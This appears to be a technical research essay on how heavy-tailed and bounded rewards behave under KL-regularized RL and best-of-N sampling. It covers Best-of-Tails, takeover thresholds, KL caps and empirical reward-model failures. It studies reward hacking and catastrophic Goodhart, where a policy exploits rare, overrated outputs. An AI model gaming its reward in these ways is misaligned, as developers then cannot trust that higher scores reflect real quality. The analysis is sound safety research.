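Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, fitted such a tail to 565 armed conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. After rescaling casualties to the then-current world population of 7.2 billion, they estimated ξ at about 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. Taken at face value, this estimate implies infinite expected casualties, yet no war can kill more people than are alive. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*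 (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), they fitted 72 epidemics in the same way and obtained 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52.

The data give no hint of the maximum, because no conflict in the dataset killed more than 19% of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore bring H in from outside. They transform each observation Y, whose lowest possible value is L, into

Z = L − H · log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

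Far below H, Z is nearly equal to Y, but as Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. Fitting an unbounded power law to Z and converting the result back gives a finite mean for Y, called the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled casualties, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million and the sample average is 13.9 million.

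The sample average can be so far off because the dataset contains no event above a fifth of H. In a power law cut at H, with the exponent fitted to wars, such events contribute about 45% of the mean. The mean also depends on H. When Cirillo and Taleb raised H from 7.2 to 9 billion, the shadow mean rose to 40.4 million. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 3, by contrast, raising H from one million to one billion changes the mean by less than one part in a billion.

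A reward with an apparently infinite mean would have the same problem, and its developers would find it harder to correct for. World population gives a firm and fairly tight upper bound H, but the bound derived from the size of a reward model's final vector may lie far above any score that a text can reach.

### Extreme value theory at a finite endpoint

Extreme value theory describes the highest of N independent draws as N grows. The theory rescales this maximum by subtracting one number and dividing by another, both chosen for each N, to keep it from growing without bound or settling on a constant. If the rescaled maximum has a non-degenerate limit, meaning one not concentrated on a single value, then by Gnedenko's theorem that limit is one of three types. *Weak Convergence (IIA)* (2018) works through an example of each. Exponential draws lead to the Gumbel type, Pareto draws to the Fréchet,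 and uniform draws between 0 and 1 to the Weibull.

The Fréchet type requires a power-law tail without a maximum, so no bounded reward belongs to it. Taleb and Cirillo assign every variable with a finite upper bound to the Weibull type instead. This is slightly too strong, because a tail that thins out fast enough near the bound H, such as exp(−1/(H − t)), has a Gumbel limit. The assignment is correct for the truncated Pareto distribution. Close to H, its survival function is nearly a straight line falling to zero, so it has the same limit as a uniform distribution, though the two are otherwise very different. This limit matters little here. In the table of maxima, with a cut at one million, the highest draw grows as it would under an uncut power law until N is around 10^18.

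When the set of outputs is finite, the highest reward among N draws has no non-degenerate limiting distribution. As N grows, that reward almost certainly equals the maximum H, and shifting and rescaling can move this single value but cannot spread it out. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) treats this case, a jump at a finite right endpoint, as one of two ways in which discrete distributions can lack a non-degenerate limit. The other can occur even without a maximum. According to *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables* (2015), which cites a 1983 theorem of Leadbetter and colleagues, it happens if the jumps stay too large far out in the tail. The Poisson and geometric distributions are the usual examples.

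One remedy is to let the distribution change with N. *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (2024) mentions such sequences, called triangular arrays, as the typical approach to discrete distributions, and the growing cutoff of Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky is an example. For a given language model and a given N, however, an approximation with a known error is more useful. Suppose the survival function of the reward is within δ of some reference curve at every threshold. Then the probability that the highest of N draws stays below any given level differs from the reference value by at most N·δ, because |a^N − b^N| ≤ N·|a − b| for numbers between 0 and 1. If a Pareto curve is accurate to within one in a million, it gives these probabilities to within 0.001 for best-of-1,000, but for best-of-1,000,000 the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

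### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed" for a bounded reward

In their footnote, Kwa and colleagues ask for a heavy-tailed law that fits the reward well on its support, the set of values it can take. The fit has to hold for surprisals, not only for probabilities. If ordinary texts have Gaussian scores and the billion-point string again has probability 10^−2000, a plain Gaussian matches the reward's survival function to within 10^−2000 at every threshold, yet it misses the string, the one feature that could cause catastrophic Goodhart.

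The sub-Weibull family that Zhang and colleagues use can make "fits well" more precise. A variable X belongs to it with exponent θ if, for some scale K, the average of exp((|X|/K)^θ) is at most 2. An exponent of 2 corresponds to Gaussian-like tails, and an exponent below 1 to heavy ones. Every bounded reward belongs to the family for every θ, so the informative part is how large K must be. For a reward with survival function exp(−√t), cut off at 10,000, the smallest valid K is about 4 with θ = 1/2 and about 1,000 with θ = 2, although the reward's mean is only 2. The heavy-tailed description is therefore much tighter, though both are true.

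A second approach keeps the idea behind the formal definition and drops the limit. Plot the surprisal of exceeding t against t. The reward counts as heavy-tailed over a range if the curve keeps getting flatter there, so that each further unit of reward costs fewer nats than the one before. For the truncated Pareto distribution with exponent 3, the slope is

3 / [t · (1 − (t/H)³)].

The surprisal added by each extra unit of reward falls until t reaches 63% of H, then rises without limit as t approaches H. With H at one million, an extra unit of reward adds 3 nats at t = 1 and about six millionths of a nat at t = 630,000, where the total surprisal is 40 nats. The range of t that matters depends on the optimization method. Best-of-N seldom reaches events with a surprisal much above log N, which is about 7 nats for 1,000 draws.

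The third meaning concerns how many outputs score close to the maximum. It comes from a method for choosing among sampled responses.

### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) observe in *Best-of-Tails* that best-of-N can select samples that the reward model overrates, while more cautious selection rules can waste good samples. They argue that the right degree of caution depends on the tail of the reward distribution for each prompt.

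They scale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1 and study its gap from the maximum, G = 1 − reward. Their model sets

P(G ≤ g) = g^(1/κ),

with a parameter κ for each prompt. They call the tail heavy when κ is large and light when it is small. At κ = 1 the reward is uniform, and 1% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum. At κ = 9 the average reward is 0.9, and 60% of outputs score that close to the top. At κ = 1/9 the average is 0.1, and the share near the top is 10^−18.

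The word "heavy" comes from a change of variable. The reciprocal 1/G exceeds z with probability z^(−1/κ), which is a Pareto distribution with shape parameter κ. Hsu and colleagues can therefore use the Hill estimator, a standard tool for Pareto tails. They take the k highest-scoring responses out of N, with k about √N, and average the logarithm of

(gap of the next-best response after these k) / (gap of each response).

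But 1/G has the heavy tail, not the reward. In extreme value theory, the reward's shape parameter is −κ, so a larger κ puts the reward further from a power law.

Their theory compares two ways of reweighting the base policy: exponential tilting, which they call optimistic and which uses weights exp(reward/λ), and a pessimistic method whose weights rise only linearly with the reward. They bound the regret, which is the shortfall in true reward relative to the best policy. The bound falls with the gain in proxy reward and rises with the reward model's error times a distortion factor. For small κ, the two methods have nearly the same distortion, and tilting gains more proxy reward. For large κ, the formula gives tilting a distortion factor of 1 + 1/(4λ²κ), which grows rapidly as λ shrinks, while the factor for linear weights stays moderate. They conclude that optimism is better when tails are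 light and pessimism is better when they are heavy.

The formula for tilting at large κ is wrong when λ is small. Its proof expands exp(−G/λ) in powers of G and drops the terms above G², but the average of G^j is about 1/(jκ), so the dropped terms are of the same order in 1/κ as those it keeps. At κ = 9 and λ = 0.01, the formula gives a distortion factor of about 279, while direct integration gives 1.28. Linear weights give 1.03, so tilting distorts more, but the difference is modest. It disappears as κ grows, because nearly all outputs then have nearly the same score and reweighting changes little.

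The method itself moves between the two kinds of weights. Its penalty is a Tsallis divergence, whose order q gives exponential weights as q approaches 1 and linear weights at q = 2. For each prompt it sets

q = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ̂ is the estimate of κ, and κ₀ is by default the median estimate over all prompts. With this default, half of the prompts always get a q of at least 1.5, however heavy or light their tails are in absolute terms.

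Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with automatically checkable answers. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, they used a smaller model and measured true quality with another reward model. They paired the language models with four proxy reward models, drew at least 4,096 responses per prompt, and simulated selection from up to 1,024 of them. Under best-of-N and exponential weights, true reward typically rose at first and then fell as N grew. Linear weights avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than linear weights without the decline, though in some pairings it only matched the better of the existing methods.

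These results support a compromise between the two kinds of weights more strongly than they support the theory about tails. The comparison methods did not include a fixed intermediate order such as q = 1.5, so the benefit of estimating κ for each prompt remains unclear. Hsu and colleagues call their formula for q a heuristic. They warn that the Hill estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and that a reward distribution with several peaks can distort it.

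### Where the definitions disagree

A power law fits the earlier truncated Pareto distribution, with exponent 3 and a maximum of one million, over five orders of magnitude, and its surprisal curve flattens up to 630,000. When Best-of-Tails is applied to 1,024 draws from this distribution, with scores divided by one million, all the gaps are almost exactly 1 because the 32 highest draws are only a little above 3 in the original units. This makes κ̂ about 0.0000016. With κ₀ at 0.1, a value Hsu and colleagues use for AlpacaFarm, q is 1.000016. The method therefore treats this reward as extremely light-tailed and applies exponential weights.

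At κ = 9, Best-of-Tails classes the reward as heavy-tailed, but no output scores more than 0.1 above the average, so rare extreme scores cannot raise the mean by more than that. No member of the family is heavy-tailed by the flattening criterion, because the surprisal of a reward above x is −log(1 − x)/κ. This curve gets steeper everywhere, and κ changes only its scale.

| Reward | Heavy-tailed law fits over the support | Surprisal curve flattens | Best-of-Tails, with κ₀ = 0.1 |
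|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto with exponent 3, truncated at one million | Yes, except near the maximum | Yes, up to 630,000 | Light |
| Best-of-Tails model with κ = 9 | No | No | Heavy |
| Gaussian scores plus one string worth a billion | No familiar law fits | Yes, between ordinary scores and the string | Light |

Taken literally, the Best-of-Tails definition makes every reward on a finite set of outputs as heavy-tailed as possible, even though all such rewards are light-tailed under the formal definition. The probability that a response scores within g of the maximum never falls below m, the probability of the top-scoring outputs, so no finite κ describes the reward all the way to its maximum. If a sampled response reaches the maximum exactly, its gap from the maximum is zero and the Hill estimate is normally infinite.

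The remaining two definitions give different results for the string worth a billion. The survival function stays flat at 10^−2000 between the highest ordinary score and the string's score, unlike any power law or log-normal distribution. Yet the string yields about 217,000 units of reward per nat of surprisal, compared with 0.19 for a Gaussian score of 10, which has a surprisal of about 53 nats. A test that only checks whether a standard heavy-tailed law fits would classify this reward as safe.

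## How large must a rare reward be to move a KL-regularized policy?

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy mostly produces a rare, high-reward event roughly when the event's extra reward exceeds its surprisal multiplied by the KL penalty coefficient β. If developers cap the KL divergence instead, the policy can produce the event only occasionally, but this may still raise its average reward a lot. Both results depend on the ratio of extra reward to surprisal.

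### The takeover condition

Suppose a set of outputs has total probability q under the base policy π0. Every output in the set has reward R, and every other output has reward 0. Before normalization, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of the set by exp(R/β) and leaves the rest unchanged. The optimal policy therefore gives the set a probability a, where

a = q·exp(R/β) / (q·exp(R/β) + 1 − q).

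The formula is simpler in terms of the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p):

logit(a) = logit(q) + R/β.

The set reaches a probability of one half when R equals β·log((1−q)/q). When q is small, this is almost exactly β·log(1/q), the set's surprisal in nats times the KL penalty per nat.

Suppose q = e^(−50), about 2 × 10^−22, and β = 0.1. The threshold is then R = 5. The optimal policy produces the event with probability 0.00005 at R = 4, 0.5 at R = 5, and 0.99995 at R = 6. Raising that probability from 1% to 99% takes an extra 9.2β of reward, here 0.92, however rare the event is. For an event of probability 10^−2000, the threshold at the same β is about 460, but the same increase still takes 0.92.

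The KL divergence needed to concentrate a policy on a set of texts depends on the set's total probability under the reference policy, not that of any single text. If 10^20 texts have probability 10^−40 each and share a high reward, concentrating the policy on the whole set requires 46 nats, while concentrating it on one text requires 92.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding relation for pairs of outputs. The less likely output overtakes the other when the difference in reward, divided by the difference in surprisal, exceeds β. In the paper's example, one output has a reward of 0.75 and a surprisal of 4.05 nats, and the other has a reward of 1 and a surprisal of 5.95 nats, so the switch should occur at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the more likely output under the computed optimal policies changes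 between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a checker that gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. Because R is fixed, the condition limits how rare correct answers can be. They receive most of the tuned policy's probability if their surprisal under the base policy is below 1/β. At β = 0.1, the base policy must find a correct answer at least about once in 22,000 attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used, which raises the limit to 1,000 nats. At that β, an event of probability 10^−2000 would need an extra reward of only 4.6.

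RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the tilted optimum describes training only when the objective includes the KL penalty, which some reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards omits. Without the penalty, any extra reward is enough to move the optimal policy, however rare the event.

Just above the threshold, the optimal policy differs greatly from one that never produces the event but scores only slightly better on the penalized objective. A policy that never produces the event but otherwise behaves like π0 falls short of the best penalized objective by β·log(1/(1−a)). This follows from the identity behind the tilted optimum, which Dandapanthula and colleagues also derive. In the example with q = e^(−50), the shortfall is 0.07 units of reward at R = 5, 1 at R = 6 and 5 at R = 10.

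### Competition from ordinary outputs

The condition so far assumes that all ordinary outputs have the same reward. If their rewards vary, tilting also favors the better ordinary outputs, so the rare event's extra reward must be measured from β·log E[exp(U/β)], which is higher than the mean ordinary reward. Both averages are taken over ordinary outputs under π0.

If ordinary scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the level lies σ²/(2β) above the mean. To take over, the event needs a score above the mean of about

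σ²/(2β) + β·log(1/q).

With σ = 1, β = 0.1 and a surprisal of 50 nats, the event needs a score of 10 instead of 5. Raising or lowering β increases the required score. At β = 1 it is 50.5, mainly because of the penalty. At β = 0.01 it is also 50.5, but because the optimal policy already draws ordinary outputs from extremely far out in the Gaussian tail.

The smallest requirement at any β is σ·√(2·log(1/q)). This is close to the score that a Gaussian reaches with probability q, which is 9.7 standard deviations above the mean when log(1/q) is 50 nats. A rare output can therefore dominate the policy only if it scores higher than the trend of ordinary scores predicts. The highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found by adversarial search had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats, so it would have needed a score about 52 standard deviations above the mean. These figures assume that ordinary scores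 stay Gaussian that far out. On a finite set, ordinary scores also have a maximum, and the output with the highest reward always dominates once β is small enough.

### Other dynamics and the reverse penalty

The logit also appears in models of training over time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) follows the probability p of one class of answers when a noisy checker supplies the reward. The KL term changes p at the rate

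−β·p(1−p)·[logit(p) − logit(p_ref)],

where p_ref is the value under the base policy. If the reward pushes p upward at the rate R·p(1−p), as in simple gradient ascent on the expected reward, the two forces balance exactly at the takeover condition. The paper's own reward term gives a less extreme result. For small β, the losing class keeps a share of about (β/c)·log(c/β), where c measures the strength of the reward signal. That share shrinks roughly in proportion to β, whereas under the exact tilt it shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

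Reversing the penalty changes the condition much more. GX-Chen and colleagues also solve for the best policy when the penalty is β·KL(π0‖π), with the average taken over the base policy's outputs. This version penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to outputs that π0 produces, but hardly penalizes it for adding outputs that π0 almost never produces. For a single rare event, their solution gives a probability of almost zero if R is below β and about 1 − β/R if R is above it, so the required reward no longer depends on the surprisal. With β = 0.1, an event with base probability e^(−50) reaches probability one half at R = 0.2 instead of 5, and an event with base probability 10^(−2000) reaches it at the same R. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have estimated this reversed divergence by accident.

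### Reward per nat

With the usual penalty, the takeover condition applies to any event "reward above t", whose base probability is the survival function F̄(t). Define the reward per nat as

t / log(1/F̄(t)).

If ordinary outputs score near zero, the optimal policy shifts most of its probability to the event roughly when this ratio exceeds β. For an unbounded heavy tail, the ratio goes to infinity, so for every β some event's reward outweighs its KL penalty, which is why no optimal policy exists.

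The table gives the reward per nat of events with different surprisals. All the Pareto distributions have exponent 2 and minimum 1.

| Reward distribution | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats | 40 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, no maximum | 2.4 | 14.8 | 1,101 | 12 million |
| Pareto, truncated at one million | 2.4 | 14.8 | 1,101 | 25,000 |
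| Pareto, truncated at 100 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

As the reward t increases, the ratio of t to its surprisal falls for the Gaussian, stays constant for the exponential and rises for the Pareto. For a truncated Pareto, the ratio rises and then falls, because each further nat of surprisal adds almost no reward near the maximum. With a maximum of one million, the ratio peaks at about 32,000 near t = 966,000. With a maximum of 100, it peaks at 8.4 near t = 90, where the surprisal is about 11 nats.

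This suggests calling a bounded reward effectively heavy-tailed if its reward per nat rises substantially over the range of KL divergence that the optimization can reach. This is a proposal, not an established definition. The Pareto truncated at 100 would count as heavy-tailed for best-of-1,000, which rarely goes much beyond 7 nats, but not for a method that reaches 40 nats. A reward with Gaussian scores plus one string worth a billion would also count, because its reward per nat jumps at that string.

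If t is measured from the mean instead of from zero, the ratio for the exponential rises from 0.5 at t = 1 to 0.91 at t = 10 and levels off at 1, so a small rise that flattens out is not evidence of a heavy tail. The ratio can also rise or fall in the middle of a distribution without reflecting the tail. For a standard Gaussian it rises until t is about 1.35, and for the Pareto without a maximum it falls until t is about 2.7. A rising ratio also doesn't matter if it stays far below β. Dividing every score by a million leaves the shape of the curve unchanged but makes the ratio for each event a million times smaller relative to a given β.

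Gui and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the slope of the surprisal curve of the reward model's error, which they interpret as the added improbability of the extra error needed to explain an extreme score. They prove that, with independent additive errors, the true value of best-of-N can decline as N grows only if the slope of the error's negative log density decreases somewhere. Their simulations, with N up to 512, show that the location of this decrease matters. Errors from Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always produced a decline. With 10 degrees of freedom the results were borderline, and with 30 the true value kept rising, although all of these tails are formally heavy.

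For ν degrees of freedom, that slope is steepest at √ν times the scale of the distribution and decreases beyond that point. An error exceeds this point about once in 40 draws for ν = 6, once in 200 for ν = 10 and once in 300,000 for ν = 30. With 512 draws, selection therefore goes well beyond it for ν = 6, barely beyond it for ν = 10 and nowhere near it for ν = 30. The results fit a test restricted to the reachable range much better than the formal definition.

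### What a small cap allows

A cap on the KL divergence limits how often the policy can produce a rare event. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, study the largest probability that an event can have under any distribution close to a reference distribution. They wanted to protect risk estimates, such as those for large insurance claims, against errors in the assumed model. For a KL cap of d nats and an event of small base probability q, their result gives approximately

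a ≈ d / log(1/q).

The gain in mean reward, a·R, is about d times the event's reward per nat, R/log(1/q). The exact gain is somewhat larger, because raising the event's probability from q to a small value a adds only about log(a/q) − 1 nats of KL divergence per unit of a. For q = e^(−50) and a cap of d = 0.01 nats, the approximation gives a = 0.0002 and the exact calculation gives a = 0.00025.

Under a power law, the surprisal of exceeding t grows only as log t, so the largest probability of exceeding t that a KL cap allows falls only as 1/log t. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) prove in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* that even the smallest KL cap around a standard reference distribution, such as the exponential or the Pareto, typically admits distributions with infinite mean or variance. They consider the worst-case estimates useless and recommend divergences of a higher order.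 At order 2, the worst-case tail around a power law with exponent 3 is a power law with exponent 1.5, which still has a finite mean.

A bounded reward has a finite mean under every policy, but the mean can still rise a lot under a very small cap on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove their Theorem 1 by raising the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t. The same construction works for a truncated Pareto distribution as long as t is below the maximum H. For exponent 2, outputs above t have an average reward of 2tH/(t + H), compared with 2t if there is no maximum.

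With H at one million, t at 100,000 and c at 10, one in 10,000 of the policy's outputs has a reward above the threshold, and the average reward of those outputs is about 182,000. The table compares this case with one that has a much lower maximum. Its last column gives the largest possible gain for a Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation at the same divergence.

| Maximum H | Threshold t | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest Gaussian gain |
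|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 100,000 | 18.2 | 0.00128 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 12.9 | 1.12 | 3.4 |

A policy could gain only 0.05 at 0.00128 nats from a Gaussian reward with standard deviation 1. In the first row, truncating the Pareto has hardly any effect, since the gain at the same divergence would be 20 without a maximum. In the second row, the gain is still almost four times the Gaussian one, but 20% of the policy's outputs have to exceed the threshold. Raising t further does not help much, since at t = 90 the gain is 10.3 and the divergence is still 0.84 nats.

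An exponential tilt uses the divergence better than the construction does. With a maximum reward of one million, the best policy at 0.00128 nats is a tilt with β ≈ 49,500, which gains about 67. If true value V is Gaussian under π0, the same divergence can change its mean by at most 0.05 standard deviations, so reward can rise with little change in true value, which is catastrophic Goodhart in practice.

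### A cap and a fixed penalty

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the tilted policies give the best trade-off between reward and divergence as β varies. Every cap on divergence that restricts the policy therefore corresponds to some β. But for a truncated heavy tail, only a narrow range of β gives a small divergence. The table gives the optimal policies for the Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a maximum of one million.

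| Penalty coefficient β | Probability of a reward above 500,000 | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 56 | 0.001 |
| 40,000 | 0.7% | 6,200 | 0.15 |
| 35,000 | 17% | 161,000 | 4.4 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 920,000 | 28 |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | 979,000 | 30 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 999,999 | 40 |

The switch happens near β = 33,000, close to the highest reward per nat, which is 32,000. Ordinary scores average 2 here, so developers who choose β to suit them would pick a far lower value. The optimal policy would then earn near-maximal rewards almost all the time, at a substantial divergence. Developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at 0.5 nats would instead arrive near β = 38,000, with a mean reward of about 20,000. The policies in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues have a high reward and a tiny divergence. They are therefore relevant when the divergence is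 capped or targeted at a small value, and have little to do with the optimum at an ordinary fixed penalty.

A small cap on KL divergence keeps the true value V near the base policy's level because the policy hardly changes. A divergence of 40 nats allows the mean of a Gaussian V to move by up to 8.9 standard deviations in either direction. At a low fixed penalty, the effect on V therefore depends on how good the top-scoring outputs really are.

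Whether a KL cap is small also depends on whether it applies per token or to the whole response. Kwa and colleagues define the penalized divergence as an average over tokens, while the divergence between distributions over whole responses is the sum. They ran one training experiment with a KL target of 0.5 and responses of up to 256 tokens. If that target applies to the whole response, the policy can use an exploit only rarely. If it is an average per token, a full-length response can diverge by 128 nats, more than enough for the truncated Pareto policy to produce near-maximal rewards every time.

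A cap on probability ratios closes this loophole. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post presenting the theorem, suggests limiting how much the odds of any action may rise. In the first row of the truncated Pareto example, the construction makes rewards above 100,000 about a million times as likely as under the base policy. If no output could become more than twice as likely, the best policy would draw only from the higher-reward half of the base policy's outputs, which would raise the mean reward from 2 to 2.8. The limit has to apply to whole texts, because doubling the probability of each of 256 tokens multiplies the probability of the text by 2^256.

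Monitoring is another possible defense. A reader of the post objected that outputs with enough reward to change the policy should be easy to catch as outliers during training. The author who replied called this fair, but worried about future training methods whose internal optimization people cannot observe. The truncated Pareto example supports the reader's point when developers can see the scores. One in 10,000 of the policy's outputs scores above 100,000, so a log of 30,000 scores would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

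## Do sampling and training reach the extreme sequences at all?

Best-of-N rarely returns an output much rarer than one in N, so it is unlikely to find most of the extreme sequences in the earlier examples. Reinforcement learning can reach far rarer sequences, but usually only when smaller rewards along the way lead it there. Neither procedure computes the optimal policy π* directly, because both get reward information only from the outputs they sample.

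### What best-of-N can find

Best-of-N returns one of N draws from the base policy π0, so it can make an output at most N times as likely as it is under π0. Kwa and colleagues used adversarial search to find a string with a negative log-probability of about 1,340 nats under π0. It would take about 10^582 draws from π0 to have an even chance of getting that string.

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the N draws rank by score. For any output, let u be the probability that a draw from π0 scores lower. If ties are negligible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1 for large N. The second column of the table gives the probability that a new draw from π0 would beat the median winner.

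| Draws N | Outputs that beat the typical winner | log N − (N−1)/N, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0069% | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000069% | 12.8 |

The usual formula for the KL divergence, in the last column, is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under the winner's density. It is exact for u, but a language model returns texts, and each text covers an interval of u. A text with probability 1% covers one hundredth of the range, and a reader can't tell from the text where in that interval u fell. Merging values this way cannot increase a divergence, so the formula is only an upper bound for discrete outputs.

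The excess is usually negligible for long texts but can be large for short answers. If the top-scoring answer has a base probability of 1%, another bound from Beirami and colleagues limits the divergence at N = 1,000 to 4.6 nats instead of 5.9.

Two policies with similar divergences can have very different mean rewards. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a maximum of one million, the optimal policy with a divergence of 4.4 nats has a mean reward of 161,000. Best-of-1,000 has a larger divergence, up to 5.9 nats, but a mean reward of about 56. The optimal policy makes outputs near the maximum billions of times as likely as before, while best-of-1,000 can make them at most 1,000 times as likely.

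The two methods do coincide for some rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives an example in which the reward falls short of its maximum by an exponentially distributed amount. If c is the average shortfall, tilting with penalty coefficient β multiplies the density at quantile u by a constant times u^(c/β), as best-of-N does with N = 1 + c/β. For a discrete version of the example, the paper proves that the divergence between the two policies goes to zero as the vocabulary grows. Sampling does so well here because the reward has no long upper tail.

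The time and compute that sampling takes usually keep N small. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that a batch of parallel responses finishes only when its longest response does, so larger batches tend to make users wait longer, while each additional response improves the best score by less. Beirami and colleagues find that values of N below 1,000 give very good trade-offs between divergence and how often the selected response beats a fresh draw.

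### How true value changes with N

What developers care about is the true value of the winner. Let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs whose score is at quantile u. The average true value of best-of-N is then

A(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity, which follows from the density of u. They credit the underlying approach to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. A single curve, Q, therefore determines the result for every N, and the reward model affects the result only through that curve.

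One more draw helps only if it beats the best of the first N. Gui and colleagues show that its value is the integral of u^N·(1−u) over the changes in Q. The factor u^N is the probability that the first N draws all lie below u, and 1−u is the probability that the new one lies above it. Their product peaks at u = N/(N+1), so the value of the hundredth draw depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile.

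Gui and colleagues prove that A(N) cannot have more turning points than Q. Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for any bounded true value A(N) either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, but this is too strong. For a counterexample, suppose that outputs are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and worthless otherwise. The probability that best-of-N returns a good output rises to 63% at N = 3, falls to 29% near N = 25, and then rises toward 100%.

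They also determine where Q ends up at the top of the ranking when true value V is bounded and the error is independent of it, with a density that is positive everywhere. Let λ be the limiting slope of the error's surprisal curve, in nats per unit of error. At extreme scores, the average true value approaches

E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)],

with both averages taken under π0. Crediting an output with one more unit of true value makes the required error one unit smaller, and therefore about λ nats more probable. The formula covers the two cases described earlier, Gaussian errors (λ infinite) and heavy-tailed errors (λ = 0), and also gives the height of the plateau between them. Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, have λ = 1/b, where b is their scale. If half of the outputs are correct, accuracy then levels off at 73% for b = 1 and at 62% for b = 2.

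The error distribution affects both the limit and how fast best-of-N approaches it. With Laplace errors, the remaining distance to the plateau shrinks exponentially in N. With Gaussian errors and a true value of either 0 or 1, the error rate falls more slowly than any power of N. With power-law errors of exponent ν, the advantage over the base policy eventually shrinks like N^(−1/ν). On a finite set of outputs, these limits can describe a long range of N, but they are not final, because best-of-N returns only the top-scoring outputs once N is large enough.

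### Defects too rare to matter

Suppose two reward models give the same curve Q except in the top share δ of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that their results under best-of-N then differ by at most

(range of true value) · (1 − (1−δ)^N),

which is no more than N·δ times the range. A defect in the top millionth of outputs can change the result of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.1% of the range, no matter how bad those outputs are. It becomes fully visible only when N is well above one million. The argument makes no assumption about tails and works for finite output sets.

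The same bound limits what a test can establish. For any maximum sample size K, Gui and colleagues construct a second curve that gives almost the same results up to K and later returns to the base policy's average. They also consider errors that are usually Gaussian but, with a small probability η, come from a power law. The power law always dominates as the sample size N goes to infinity, but its effect is negligible when N is well below 1/η. A test with 256 samples per prompt therefore provides little evidence about best-of-10,000.

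Such a delay explains why, in the simulations described earlier, Student's t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom produced a decline by N = 512 and those with 30 did not. At N = 512, the factor N^(−1/ν) is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Reducing it to 0.08 with ν = 30 would take about 3 × 10^32 draws.

Gui and colleagues ran the simulations at six correlations between score and true value. A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, true value peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. The drop after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the drop was only 0.02.

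### Best-of-N with real reward models

For a test on real text, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, and scored them with four open reward models. When the models were given both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy up to N = 256. One model, Tulu-3 8B, failed on the competition problems when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The decline was no longer statistically supported when the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been, so the unusual chat format, and not only the missing question, may have caused the failure.

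They then used public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models on each of five tasks. For each of the 65 model-task pairs, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring responses with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in six pairs, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, a single random response was better than any selection by score, and best-of-32 lowered accuracy by between 8 and 17 points. The incorrect programs with top scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had documentation.

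These six failures have little to do with extreme events. The top four of 32 responses make up an eighth of the distribution, which is too large a share to count as extreme. The six reward models also ranked a correct program above an incorrect one in only 39% to 54% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, so they ranked these programs poorly everywhere, including at the top.

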